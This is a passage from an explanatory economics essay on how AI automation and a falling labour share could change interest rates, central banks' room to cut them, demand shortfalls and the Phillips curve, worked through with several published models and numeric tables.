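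These figures come from a model, and Winberry and colleagues stress that no study has yet directly measured how much of an extra dollar a broad range of firms would invest. By their estimates, the largest AI companies would respond to interest rates almost entirely because rates change the value of future profits. As they use up their cash, some could start to behave more like small firms, cutting investment when sales or credit weaken.

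The evidence on intangible capital such as software is somewhat better. Bloesch and Weber found that spending on software and research barely reacts to interest rates, which suggests that firms investing mainly in software and research react less to rate changes. But they compared types of investment rather than types of firm. Software is also harder for a lender to seize and resell than a building, so a young software company may be short of finance and react strongly when credit tightens.

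AI firms also cannot buy more chips than manufacturers produce. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms' investment has far exceeded that of chipmakers, and that US export prices for goods with a high AI content have climbed over the past two years while other export prices changed little or fell. During such a shortage, some of the extra demand from a rate cut would raise the price of chips rather than the number installed. A rise of about 3 per cent in server prices would be enough to cancel the effect of a one-percentage-point cut on the annual cost of servers.

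## Would there be room left to cut interest rates?

Central banks would probably have room to cut interest rates while firms were still building AI capacity, because heavy investment tends to push rates up. They could have much less room once the building slowed. In the reference case of a model where owners save most of their extra income, the normal level of interest rates falls by about 2 to 3 percentage points, and the normal US policy rate is only about 3%. In other models, interest rates rise even as the labour share falls towards zero, so the labour share alone does not determine how much room there would be.

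### How a low R* uses up the room

The neutral policy rate, which neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down, is the natural rate of interest (R*) plus expected inflation. R* is the real rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. Liberty Street Economics puts US R* at about 1 per cent, so with inflation at 2 per cent the neutral rate is about 3 per cent. In a recession, the Federal Reserve can cut by about 3 percentage points from there to reach zero. It cannot usefully go much lower, because savers would rather hold cash than pay to keep money in a bank.

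Nobody observes R* directly, and estimates differ. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. The four estimates they take from bond prices differ from one another by about a point, as much as the rise.

If R* fell to −1 per cent and inflation was 2 per cent, the nominal neutral rate would be 1 per cent, and the central bank could cut by only one point before reaching zero. That cut might raise spending as much as a one-point cut does now, but a recession that called for three points would get only a third of the cut it needed. If inflation then fell to 1 per cent while the policy rate stayed at zero, the real interest rate would rise from −2 to −1 per cent and the recession would deepen. With R* below −2 per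 cent, a central bank with 2 per cent inflation could not maintain full employment even in normal times.

If rate cuts had less effect, central banks would run out of room to cut sooner. In the simple multiplier calculation, a rate cut loses 15 per cent of its effect when the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. A central bank that would cut rates by 3 percentage points in a recession today would then need to cut by about 3.5 points for the same effect.

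### Output at a fixed interest rate

Fornaro and Wolf give the clearest account of how automation could lower R*. In their model, workers own no assets and spend all their wages, while capitalists save a growing share of their income as they get richer.

Let a be the capital share and Y be output, so that capital income is aY. In the long run, with everything settled:

- Workers buy output worth their wages, (1 − a)Y. Capitalists and investing firms have to buy the rest, which equals aY.
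- Firms hold capital worth K = aY / (r + δ), the same formula as in the section on asset prices, and spend δK replacing what wears out.
- Capitalists consume B × K^0.18, where B depends only on the real interest rate. Doubling their wealth raises their consumption by only 13 per cent.

Together these give aY = B × K^0.18 + δK. If the interest rate does not change, K depends only on aY, so only one level of capital income satisfies the equation. Capital income must therefore be the same before and after automation, which means that

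new output / old output = old capital share / new capital share.

This explains the 7 per cent fall in Fornaro and Wolf's example, where the capital share rises from 40 to 43 per cent. In the reference case, the share rises from 40 to 60 per cent and output falls by a third. Output falls from 100 to 67 whether AI would have allowed the economy to produce 100 or 150. Capital income stays at 40, while total wages drop from 60 to 27.

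Each firm automates to cut its own costs and sell more, even though the wages lost when all firms do so reduce everybody's sales. Fornaro and Wolf show that sales can fall even at the firms that automate.

The one-third fall in output is better read as the size of the gap that lower interest rates would have to fill, because no central bank would leave its rate unchanged during such a fall. The figure also depends on workers saving nothing. The next table uses a simpler calculation, in which investment stays fixed and each group spends a constant fraction of its income. Output is then multiplied by (1 − average MPC before) / (1 − average MPC after).

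| Workers spend | Owners spend | Change in output when the labour share falls from 60 to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −33% |
| 100% | 60% | −33% |
| 95% | 60% | −27% |
| 60% | 5% | −15% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% |

If workers spend everything, the result is the same whether owners spend 5 or 60 per cent, because owners do all the saving in both cases and their saving has to match the same amount of investment. The fourth row uses the MPCs from the employment section, which suit temporary changes in income. People probably spend more of a lasting change, so the third row may be a better guide. The shortfall is large in both rows, but it disappears if workers and owners spend the same share of their income.

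### The path of R* at full employment

Fornaro and Wolf then let the central bank adjust the interest rate to keep everyone employed. R* rises at first because firms have to invest heavily to use the new technology. Workers consume less in this phase because the labour share drops before the economy has built the capital that makes it more productive. Once the investment boom ends, output has grown enough for workers to consume more than they did originally. But R* falls below its starting level because capitalists want to save so much. If firms find it very costly to expand investment quickly, R* falls from the beginning instead.

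The interest rate in this version is the return on capital, which starts at 5.5 per cent. Central banks influence the return on safe bonds, which is much lower because investors value being able to sell them easily. When Fornaro and Wolf add a gap of 5 percentage points between the two, the bond rate starts at 0.5 per cent. After the capital share rises by 3 percentage points, the central bank eventually cuts the bond rate to zero and cannot cut further. Unemployment rises, firms invest less, and the economy's capacity shrinks.

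The table below applies their long-run equations and parameter values to the reference case, taking output as given. Its last row subtracts the same fall in the bond rate from a neutral policy rate of 3 per cent, roughly the current US level.

| | Before | Capital share 43%, output 110 | Capital share 60%, output 100 | Capital share 60%, output 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 63 | 40 | 60 |
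| Capitalists' consumption | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Investment | 29 | 36 | 48 | 77 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Real return on bonds (R*) | 0.5% | −0.4% | −1.4% | −2.6% |
| Neutral policy rate, starting from 3% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% | −0.1% |

In the reference case, output falls by a third if the interest rate stays fixed. If the neutral rate (R*) can fall by about 2 points and the policy rate can follow it, output stays at 100. Faster growth leaves less room to cut. When output is 50 per cent higher, capitalists receive 90 instead of 60 and consume hardly any of the extra income, so the neutral rate falls to about zero and the central bank has no room left to cut in a recession.

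In this model, output is much lower if the bond rate stays even slightly above the level needed for full employment. With a capital share of 43 per cent, that level is −0.4 per cent. If the rate stops at zero, output ends up only about 2 per cent above its original level instead of 10 per cent.

That sensitivity is a reason to doubt the exact figures. In the model, a permanent one-point fall in the return on capital eventually raises demand by about 24 per cent, mostly because firms hold much more capital. If demand responded half as much, R* would have to fall about twice as far. On the other hand, firms in the last column invest half of the economy's output because capitalists want to consume so little. A rich country seems unlikely to do this permanently. If capitalists spent more of their income, R* would fall by less.

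The model also leaves out household debt, which could support demand for a while and later push R* down further, as in the research on indebted demand.

### A lower labour share with a higher R*

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published four long-run scenarios. They come from a model by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, described in the bank's *Progress and peril* (2026). Like Fornaro and Wolf's model, it has workers and capital owners with different MPCs. Its firms pay for further innovation and automation only if they expect enough sales to make it worthwhile.

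| Scenario | Output growth | Labour share | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at about 2% a year | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a constant amount | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but less than under transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its level before AI |
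| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |

The labour share falls furthest under transformative AI, where R* rises. Capital earns a high return in that scenario because AI keeps improving itself and growth keeps accelerating. In the demand bottleneck scenario, lost wages shrink the market for new products, automating the next task stops being profitable, and the return on capital drops. Which scenario occurs depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces AI firms' margins and how soon their products become obsolete. The BIS regards all of this as uncertain and gives no probabilities.

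The disagreement with Fornaro and Wolf is partly about whether growth continues. In their model, AI raises output once and the economy then settles down, so nothing offsets the extra saving. Lane makes a similar distinction. If firms adopt AI slowly, then quickly, and then run out of new uses for it, productivity ends up higher, but its growth rate and R* return to where they were. If AI makes research itself more productive, growth and R* could both be permanently higher.

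Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation, the extreme case, would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share, while wages could rise or fall. A central bank might then have plenty of room to cut rates, but wages might be too small a share of income for cuts to have much effect through them.

### What the past relationship can tell us

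US data seem at first to support a close link between low labour shares and low interest rates. R* was between 2.5 and 4 per cent from 1970 to 2000, before both it and the labour share declined. Cho and Williams estimate that when R* is one percentage point lower, the trend labour share is about 2.5 points lower. Half of any gap between the actual labour share and this trend closes in about nine months. The estimate changes little when they use different periods or allow for a separate time trend, so the relationship is probably not just a coincidence of both declining over the same period.

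It would be a misuse of this ratio to infer that the 20-point fall in the labour share in the reference case would lower R* by 8 points, from 1 to −7 per cent. Cho and Williams use R* to explain the labour share, not the reverse, and they think other changes drive both. Slower productivity growth, for example, may lower both. So may longer lives, which lead people to save more for retirement and which one theory also links to a lower labour share.

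Causation could also run from interest rates to the labour share. If cheap credit encourages firms to automate, a long period of low rates would lower the labour share. A fall in the labour share from some other cause would then have no particular effect on R*.

AI could break the historical pattern in which R* and the labour share move together. Cho and Williams expect faster trend growth to raise both, whereas full automation would raise growth and reduce the labour share. R* and the labour share may already be moving in opposite directions: the R* estimates that Christensen and Rudebusch collect have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, while the US labour share has reached a record low. This evidence is only suggestive, because Cho and Williams use a different estimate of R*, which has stayed near 1 per cent in recent years.

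### Reasons to expect higher interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. In a common version of the theory, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth raises R* by one point, so two points of extra growth would cancel the fall in R* in the reference case, where output is unchanged. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real rates should rise even if people fear that AI will kill everyone, because they would also have little reason to save.

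The effect depends on whose expectations influence saving. Workers in Fornaro and Wolf's model do not save, so their expectations cannot move interest rates. The model's capitalists also respond less to future income, because they enjoy holding wealth now. In reality some workers save, but those who expect AI to replace them may save more, even if they think the economy as a whole will boom.

In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's 2022 paper *Uneven Growth*, automation instead raises the return to wealth, because firms want more capital and households supply it only if they earn more on their savings. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, richer capitalists are willing to hold more capital at a lower return. Whether the long-run return rises or falls therefore depends on how much more owners save as they get richer, which economists have not measured for a change this large.

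A higher return on capital would not guarantee a higher R*. Central banks set a rate close to the return on safe bonds, and the gap between that return and the return on capital can change. If AI made company profits both larger and riskier, investors might demand higher returns on shares and accept lower returns on government bonds. Owners of capital would then earn high returns while the policy rate was close to its lower bound.

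Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr expects heavy investment and higher expected earnings to push R* up, and he has modestly raised his own long-run estimate because of productivity growth. Kevin Warsh, the current chair, and former governor Stephen Miran argue that AI expands what the economy can produce, so the Fed can keep rates lower without causing overheating. That argument requires demand to grow more slowly than capacity. Warsh's optimism about supply thus leads him to much the same conclusion about interest rates as Fornaro and Wolf, who are pessimistic about demand.

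Lane sees forces that could move R* in either direction. Confidence about future income would raise it by increasing investment and reducing saving, while uncertainty about jobs and about who will gain could lower it by making people save more. He also describes how R* could fall in Europe specifically, if European firms licensed AI from abroad and earned good incomes from it while investors moved their money to the United States and China. The European Central Bank could then run short of room to cut rates even if the Federal Reserve did not.

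So far, the AI investment boom has affected the whole economy less than its size suggests. The Minneapolis Fed notes that capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024 and could approach $1 trillion by 2027, compared with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has weakened. Technology also makes up about 15 per cent of US output but only 7 per cent of consumption, so its growth may raise R* by less than the same growth in things households buy. If housing recovered while AI investment kept growing, the upward pressure on R* would be stronger.

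Christensen and Rudebusch test this more directly, using inflation-protected US government bonds to estimate R*, the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around 26 major AI model releases, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. R* has still risen overall since 2020. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of that rise, and news around Federal Reserve meetings accounts for none of it.

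This counts against the idea that AI optimism explains the rise, though not decisively. Investors often know a release is coming, and news about data-centre spending, which may matter more, usually comes out on other days. The fall around releases could mean that investors expect AI to increase saving, or to hold down inflation and let the Fed keep rates low. It could also be chance, since 26 short windows is a small sample.

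### Who would buy the output?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where workers catch fish and harvest coconuts. If machines take over this work, the workers lose the wages they used to buy their share of the food. The owners now receive that income, so demand falls short only if they neither consume it nor invest it in more equipment.

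In the reference case with output at 150, workers can still buy 60, but owners and firms have to buy 90 instead of 40. If they buy only 70, firms also pay less in wages, and output settles at about 117, where 70 equals the 60 per cent of output not paid in wages. Output is then higher than before AI, but demand is 33 short of what the economy could produce, and total wages fall to 47.

Wider share ownership would reduce the shortfall in demand, because workers would spend much of their dividends. Companies would also add to demand if they reinvested their profits instead of paying them out.

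The consultancy Capital Economics argues that when AI replaces insurance brokers or travel agents, lower prices give their customers more spending power as the brokers and agents lose it. A family that saves 200 on a holiday can spend it on something else. Counting only the lost jobs misses this gain, but the gain does not remove the shortfall in the reference case, because the 40 per cent labour share already describes how income is divided after prices have adjusted. Lower prices help most when competition makes firms pass AI's savings on to customers and stops profits from taking such a large share of income.

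Investment could fill the gap for many years, particularly while countries are building data centres and power stations. But firms invest to sell something eventually, and they might stop if they expected consumers to have little to spend, as in the BIS's demand bottleneck. An economy where AI firms mainly sold to other AI firms could delay this, but the owners would still have to keep choosing investment over consumption.

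*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines why firms would automate even if they could see demand shrinking. In its model, each firm gets all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only a small part of the lost sales. Suppose a job costs 100 a year and AI can do it for 30. The firm saves 70, before the cost of fitting AI into the business. The worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay, so their income falls by 70. If they spend half of any income on the industry's products, the industry loses 35 in sales. With ten equal firms sharing the market, the firm that automated loses only 3.5.

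With these figures and a very large number of firms, the industry automates twice as many jobs as would maximise its total profit. Better AI makes the problem worse because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, and they cannot all succeed. Giving workers a share of profits helps little. With ten firms, even giving workers all the profits would reduce the excess automation by only about 9 per cent, because most of what those workers spend still goes to rival firms or other industries.

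The model measures sales in money, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that each dollar buys more when prices fall. The model's lack of a central bank matters more here. If lower interest rates replaced the spending that laid-off workers cut, firms as a group would not lose sales, and this reason for automating too much should mostly disappear. It would return once interest rates reached their lower bound.

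In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study a single region that shares its interest rate with the rest of the country and so cannot rely on a cut of its own. Local service firms choose between keeping teams of specialists who work with AI and letting AI do much of the work. A team earns the firm more on each sale, but the firm has to pay the team's salaries however low sales are. AI costs money only when the firm uses it, and the fees go to a supplier outside the region.

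Suppose a team adds 10 to a firm's profit for every 100 of sales and costs an extra 40 in salaries. The team pays for itself only if sales exceed 400. If every firm keeps its team, the wages support local sales of 500 per firm, and the teams are worth keeping. If every firm automates, sales fall to 350, and no firm can profitably rebuild its team alone. Both outcomes can last, but every firm makes more profit when they all keep their teams.

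Local ownership does not solve this problem, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the local firms. It can even widen the range of conditions in which a region gets stuck. But the fees are income for the AI company and its owners, so whether the region's loss also lowers world demand depends on what they do with the money. A large country that imports its AI could suffer the same loss of spending, but its central bank could respond by cutting rates, at least until they reached zero.

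Government borrowing could preserve some of that room by absorbing owners' savings. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate by Laubach that raising the projected US deficit by 1 per cent of GDP raises long-term real interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. By that estimate, deficits would have to rise by 7 to 8 per cent of GDP to reverse the roughly 2-point fall in R* in the reference case with unchanged output.

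## Would a given change in demand still move inflation?

A change in demand would still move inflation after a large fall in the labour share, but economists disagree about whether the effect would be larger or smaller than it is today. American evidence on robots suggests a smaller effect, with inflation reacting 15 to 17 per cent less to unemployment. A leading model of AI predicts a larger one, and in its reference case prices react more than twice as strongly to output. Much of the difference depends on whether firms can easily get more AI when demand rises. AI could also raise or lower inflation by itself, without changing how inflation responds to demand.

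### Firms' costs and the Phillips curve

When demand rises, firms usually have to pay more for each additional unit they produce. They might pay overtime, hire less experienced staff or rent extra machines at short notice. Economists call the cost of one more unit marginal cost. Lenzu writes the Phillips curve as

inflation = λ × marginal cost gap + β × expected inflation.

The marginal cost gap is the percentage by which marginal cost, relative to prices, exceeds its normal level. λ measures how strongly that gap affects inflation, and β is slightly below 1.

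The slope of the curve is the rise in inflation when output goes up by 1 per cent. It depends on λ and on how much the extra output raises marginal cost. AI could make that rise in marginal cost larger or smaller. Lenzu suggests that better forecasts of sales and stocks could help firms meet extra orders without rushing, so that costs rise less. But costs could rise more if firms come to depend on scarce chips, data or specialists. If retailers used AI to change their prices more often, λ would be larger and any rise in costs would reach customers sooner.

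Official statistics do not measure marginal cost, so economists often estimate it from wages. Suppose a worker earns 30 an hour and makes 10 units an hour, which sell for 5 each. The unit labour cost (pay per unit of output) is 3. Dividing it by the price gives 60 per cent, which is also the labour share. If wages rise by 5 per cent while productivity and prices stay the same, the unit labour cost rises to 3.15 and the labour share to 63 per cent. The firm's margin has shrunk, so it will probably raise its prices.

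Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler used the labour share in this way in 1999 to explain US inflation. Their method needs an assumption about production, because the unit labour cost is an average. In the equal-weights task model, an extra hour of work adds 1 − J times as much output as the average hour, where J is the share of tasks that capital does. This gives

marginal cost = unit labour cost / (1 − J).

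As long as J is constant, marginal cost and the unit labour cost change by the same percentage. Automation lowers J, which makes the method misleading. Suppose J falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the unit labour cost falls from 3 to 2. Marginal cost is 3/0.6 = 5 before and 2/0.4 = 5 afterwards, so firms have no reason to cut their prices. But the labour share drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and anyone using the method would conclude that marginal cost had fallen by a third and expect much lower inflation.

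The US labour share reached a record low in 2026 because pay had risen by less than prices and productivity combined. Taken at face value, the low share means that wages could catch up without firms having to raise prices further. If automation or market power has also lowered the normal labour share, firms have less room to absorb higher wages than this implies.

### Bargaining over a job that a machine could do

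Basso and Rachedi (2023), in *Robot Adoption and Inflation Dynamics*, compare how much inflation changes with unemployment in American metropolitan areas that adopted robots to different extents. The Federal Reserve sets policy for all these areas, so a change in its policy cannot by itself explain why inflation reacts more to unemployment in one area than in another.

The study's main estimate, as summarised by Brault and colleagues, is that robot adoption makes inflation in non-tradable goods and services 15 to 17 per cent less sensitive to unemployment. These are goods and services, such as restaurant meals and haircuts, whose prices depend mostly on local costs. If a one-point fall in unemployment used to raise inflation in these prices by 0.3 points, it would now raise it by about 0.25 points. To lower inflation by one point, a central bank would need unemployment to rise by about 4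 points instead of 3.3.

Basso and Rachedi's main explanation is that firms can threaten to automate. Suppose a worker earns 40,000 a year and could get 44,000 when jobs are plentiful by threatening to leave. If her employer could automate the job for 42,000, it would refuse to pay her more than that, so her rise would be 5 per cent instead of 10. In a recession she could not ask for more anyway, so the threat of automation would make no difference. Wages therefore rise less in a boom, even if the employer never automates.

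Evidence on unions supports this explanation. In a later version of the study, Basso and Rachedi find that robots weaken the link between unemployment and inflation more in highly unionised areas, where workers presumably had more bargaining power to lose.

The threat is weaker when automating is expensive. If a boom raised the cost of automating the job from 42,000 to 45,000, the worker could get her full 44,000. In Basso and Rachedi's model, the threat likewise stops working if increasing automation is costly. A shortage of computing power during a boom could therefore restore some of workers' bargaining power.

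The 2023 version of the model has a second mechanism that applies more directly to the reference case. A pay rise has less effect on prices when wages are a smaller part of costs. If wages rise by 3 per cent and other costs do not change, unit costs rise by 1.8 per cent with a labour share of 60 per cent and by 1.2 per cent with a share of 40 per cent. This one-third reduction is about twice the effect that Basso and Rachedi measure for robots.

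Other studies of robots have mixed results. *Did robots make wages less responsive to unemployment?* (2024) uses data for 33 advanced economies and finds that robots change how wages respond to unemployment. *Robots and Labour* (2020) covers 26 industries in 33 countries and concludes that robots should not have significantly affected inflation, because they raised productivity without significantly raising wages. This is fairly weak evidence against a flatter curve, since robots could leave average wages unchanged and still make them less sensitive to unemployment.

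It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. AI threatens many more kinds of job than industrial robots do, which suggests a larger effect. But many office workers do not belong to a union and may have less bargaining power to lose.

Philip Lane of the European Central Bank has raised the possibility that AI is already affecting pay in Europe. When he spoke in Dublin in October 2026, inflation was about twice the bank's 2 per cent target, but wage growth had not picked up. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), Lane said that AI had not yet changed labour market trends, but that weak hiring made it harder for workers to demand compensation for higher prices. He added that AI's potential to replace some workers could also weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce the labour share. According to trend.at's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), he had said in September that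 wages were not reacting much to the rise in energy prices.

Slow wage growth after an energy shock does not show that the Phillips curve has flattened, because the inflation did not come from higher demand. Weak hiring would hold down pay even if nobody feared AI. Lane mentioned that demand may also be weak because firms around the world are borrowing so much to build AI capacity that they are raising the cost of credit for everyone else.

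Automation could restrain inflation even if workers kept all their bargaining power. Brault and colleagues explain that, in Fueki and colleagues' model, a rate cut is followed by automation that makes wages a smaller part of costs. This "weight effect" lowers marginal cost.

Suppose wages make up 60 of a unit cost of 100. A 3 per cent pay rise adds 1.8. If machines can take over tasks that cost 10 in wages, and do them for the same 10, the unit cost rises by only 1.5. The saving is modest because firms would normally have automated already if machines were much cheaper than people. It could be larger if firms had a backlog of tasks to automate.

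### When firms run short of machines

Fornaro and Wolf reach the opposite conclusion about the slope. In their model, nominal wages are slow to change but firms can change their prices at any time. In the simplest version the nominal wage W is constant and firms cannot add capital. The effect of output on prices then follows in three steps:

- Workers receive a share 1 − J of output, so the real wage is (1 − J)Y/L, where Y is output and L is employment.
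- The price level is the nominal wage divided by the real wage, or P = WL / [(1 − J)Y].
- With a fixed amount of capital, 1 per cent more output takes about 1/(1 − J) per cent more employment. L/Y therefore rises by 1/(1 − J) − 1 = J/(1 − J) per cent, and prices rise by the same percentage.

The price level thus varies with the ratio of output to potential output, raised to the power J/(1 − J). In the reference case, this exponent rises from 0.67 to 1.5. (Fornaro and Wolf print the exponent as 1/(1 − J), but their own equations for the wage share and employment give J/(1 − J).)

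| | Capital share 40% | Capital share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra employment needed for 1% more output | 1.67% | 2.5% |
| Rise in prices for 1% more output | 0.67% | 1.5% |
| Rise in prices for 1% more employment | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Prices react more because firms run short of capital. When they hire more people to work with the same machines, each new person adds less output than the last. Firms also compete for the machines, which pushes up the cost of using them, and that cost is now a larger share of total costs. An AI-intensive firm, for instance, might pay its staff the same as before but much more for computing power.

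After the fall in the labour share, prices react 50 per cent more strongly relative to employment, compared with 125 per cent relative to output. The employment figure is the fairer one to compare with Basso and Rachedi's, because they measure how inflation responds to unemployment.

When Fornaro and Wolf simulate the full model, wages respond as well. Each 1 per cent of employment above its normal level adds 0.5 percentage points to annual wage growth, but each 1 per cent below it subtracts only 0.1 points, because employers rarely cut pay. Holding capital fixed and adding this to the price effect gives the following changes in prices in the first year:

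| | Capital share 40% | Capital share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1% above potential | +1.5% | +2.75% |
| Output 1% below potential | −0.8% | −1.75% |

In the table, a lower labour share more than doubles the response of prices to a slump and increases their response to a boom by about 80 per cent. A rate rise could therefore bring inflation down more easily, because wages, which hardly ever fall, make up less of firms' costs. The effects would be smaller in a real economy, where most firms change their prices only occasionally.

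### Why automation can raise inflation at first

Automation can also shift the whole Phillips curve, so that inflation changes at full employment even if the slope stays the same. In Fornaro and Wolf's simplest version, the price level at full employment is proportional to

W / [(1 − J) × potential output].

The denominator of this fraction is the total real wages that firms can pay while employing everyone. If automation lowers the labour share proportionally more than it raises potential output, real wages have to fall. Nominal wages are slow to fall, so prices have to rise instead.

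| | Labour share × potential output | Price level at full employment, with nominal wages unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 100 |
| Capital share 43%, before firms build new capital | 57.3 | 105 |
| Capital share 43%, after they have built it | 62.7 | 96 |
| Capital share 60%, output unchanged | 40 | 150 |
| Capital share 60%, output 50 per cent higher | 60 | 100 |

The second and third rows use the parameters of Fornaro and Wolf's example. Automation eventually raises potential output by 10 per cent, but by only 0.6 per cent before firms have built the capital to make full use of it. Prices therefore rise first and fall later. In their simulation, the technology arrives over several years, and inflation rises early on, then runs slightly below target for a period. If the central bank prevents any rise in inflation, employment falls at the start instead.

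A 50 per cent rise in the price level, as in the fourth row, would be a disaster if it came quickly but might hardly be noticeable over a long period. If employers froze pay and inflation stayed at 2 per cent, real wages would fall by a third in about 20 years. The conflict between jobs and inflation arises when automation lowers the real wage consistent with full employment faster than that.

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argues that AI will lower inflation by making firms more productive. The Bank of England's *productivity and inflation dynamics* finds that this depends on the kind of productivity gain. A one-off gain lowers costs and prices, and inflation then returns to target. Faster productivity growth makes people expect higher incomes, and if they spend more before the gains arrive, inflation rises unless the central bank tightens policy.

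Similarly, Lane said in a July 2026 speech published by the ECB that the early rise in inflation would be much smaller if people adjusted their spending only slowly as productivity improved. He also expected the effect to depend on whether AI mainly makes labour or capital more productive, and on how much bargaining power workers have.

Early inflation could therefore come from people spending income they expect to receive later, or from automation that requires lower real wages. The labour market would help distinguish the two, because the first should come with plentiful jobs and the second with weak demand for workers. Both could happen at once in different parts of the economy.

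### One interest rate for two sectors

Brault and colleagues model an economy in which one sector, with 30 per cent of spending and workers, adopts AI and the other does not. They assume that wages cannot fall, prices adjust slowly, and neither workers nor machines can move between sectors.

In a comparison of two kinds of AI, augmentation makes workers in the AI sector 3 per cent more productive in the tasks they keep, while automation raises the share of the sector's tasks done by capital from 30 to 34 per cent. Both would raise the sector's output by about 2 per cent if everyone stayed employed, but both cause unemployment without an interest rate cut.

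Augmentation reduces employment because prices are slow to fall. Firms need fewer workers for each unit, and they do not sell enough extra units to keep everyone busy. Automation also takes tasks away from workers directly. Firms compete for a fixed number of machines and drive up the cost of using them, so the sector's prices rise and its sales fall.

A rate cut can restore full employment in the AI sector, but households divide any extra spending between the two sectors in fixed proportions. The other sector already employs all its workers, so its share of the extra spending only raises prices. The next table shows the changes in spending and prices that accompany a return to full employment, calculated from the model's equations.

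| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate that suits the unaffected sector | 4.17% | 4.17% |
| Policy rate that suits the AI sector | 2.68% | 0.83% |
| Rate cut needed (percentage points) | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Rise in total spending | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Prices in the unaffected sector | +1.4% | +3.3% |
| Prices in the AI sector | −0.6% | +1.2% |
| Overall inflation if the AI sector has 30% of spending | 0.8% | 2.7% |
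| Overall inflation if it has 50% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Overall inflation if it has 70% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

When AI augments labour, falling prices in the AI sector can hide rising prices elsewhere. If the AI sector accounts for 70 per cent of spending, overall inflation is zero, but the appropriate interest rates for the two sectors still differ by about 1.5 percentage points. A central bank that looked only at headline inflation would miss this. When AI automates labour, prices rise in both sectors, so the problem shows up in headline inflation whatever the AI sector's share of spending.

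The effect of extra demand on inflation depends on which sectors have spare workers. If there is unemployment in both the sector affected by AI and the unaffected one, more demand creates jobs with hardly any inflation. Once the unaffected sector reaches full employment, lowering total unemployment by one point adds 1.98 points to inflation with augmentation and 1.95 with automation. When both sectors are at full employment, more demand only raises prices. Brault and colleagues conclude that automation moves the Phillips curve outwards but hardly changes its slope. However, they model a small shock, which adds 4 points to capital's share of tasks in less than a third of the economy, so their result doesn't rule out a much steeper curve after a 20-point shift across the whole economy.

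The gap between the two interest rates also depends on how easily people and machines can move:

| | Gap with augmentation (points) | Gap with automation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Workers can change sector at no cost | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Machines can change sector at no cost | 1.06 | 4.09 |
| Prices are fully flexible | 0 | 5.99 |

When workers can move between sectors, the unaffected sector hires some of those who lost their jobs, so it can meet extra demand by producing more. When machines can move, automation is harder to deal with because the AI sector draws them away from the unaffected sector, whose costs then rise. Flexible prices solve the problem for augmentation, since firms cut their prices at once and sell enough to keep their staff. With automation, firms pass on the higher cost of machines at once and sell even less.

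These results for automation depend on machines being scarce. Brault and colleagues acknowledge that prices in the AI sector might fall if firms could get more machines quickly.

### Which costs rise with demand?

The models give different results largely because they differ in which costs respond to demand. The next table takes each assumption separately and shows how much prices rise when output goes up by 1 per cent, if firms pass on their higher costs in full.

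| Wages | Cost of using capital | Capital share 40% | Capital share 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not change | Rises because capital is scarce | 0.67% | 1.5% |
| Do not change | Does not change | 0% | 0% |
| Rise by 1% | Rises because capital is scarce | 1.67% | 2.5% |
| Rise by 1% | Does not change | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rise by 1% before AI and 0.5% after it | Does not change | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The first row is Fornaro and Wolf's simplest version. The last two rows are closest to Basso and Rachedi's two mechanisms, and the fall in wage growth from 1 to 0.5 per cent is invented for illustration. A lower labour share weakens the effect of wages on prices only if the cost of capital stays the same. If the owners of machines can charge more whenever wages rise, a 3 per cent pay rise eventually adds 3 per cent to prices, whatever the labour share.

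If firms were slow to change their prices, all the figures in the table would be smaller, at least at first. The speed of price changes also helps explain why the figures differ so much between models. Firms in Fornaro and Wolf's model pass on higher costs immediately, while those in the models of Brault et al. and Fueki et al. do so gradually.

The curve could plausibly be steeper at some times and flatter at others. While chips are scarce, extra demand for AI services could push up costs quite quickly. After several years of data-centre construction, firms might be able to rent as much computing power as they wanted at a stable price. Workers would then be easier to replace in a boom, and prices would react less to demand.

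The effect of a rate cut on inflation depends on both this slope and the cut's effect on demand, which was 15 per cent smaller in the simple multiplier calculation. If wages do not change and capital is scarce, as in the first row, the cut would still raise prices by about 90 per cent more than before. If wages rise by 1 per cent and capital is available at an unchanged cost, the cut would raise prices by about 43 per cent less than before.

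## What should central banks and governments do differently?

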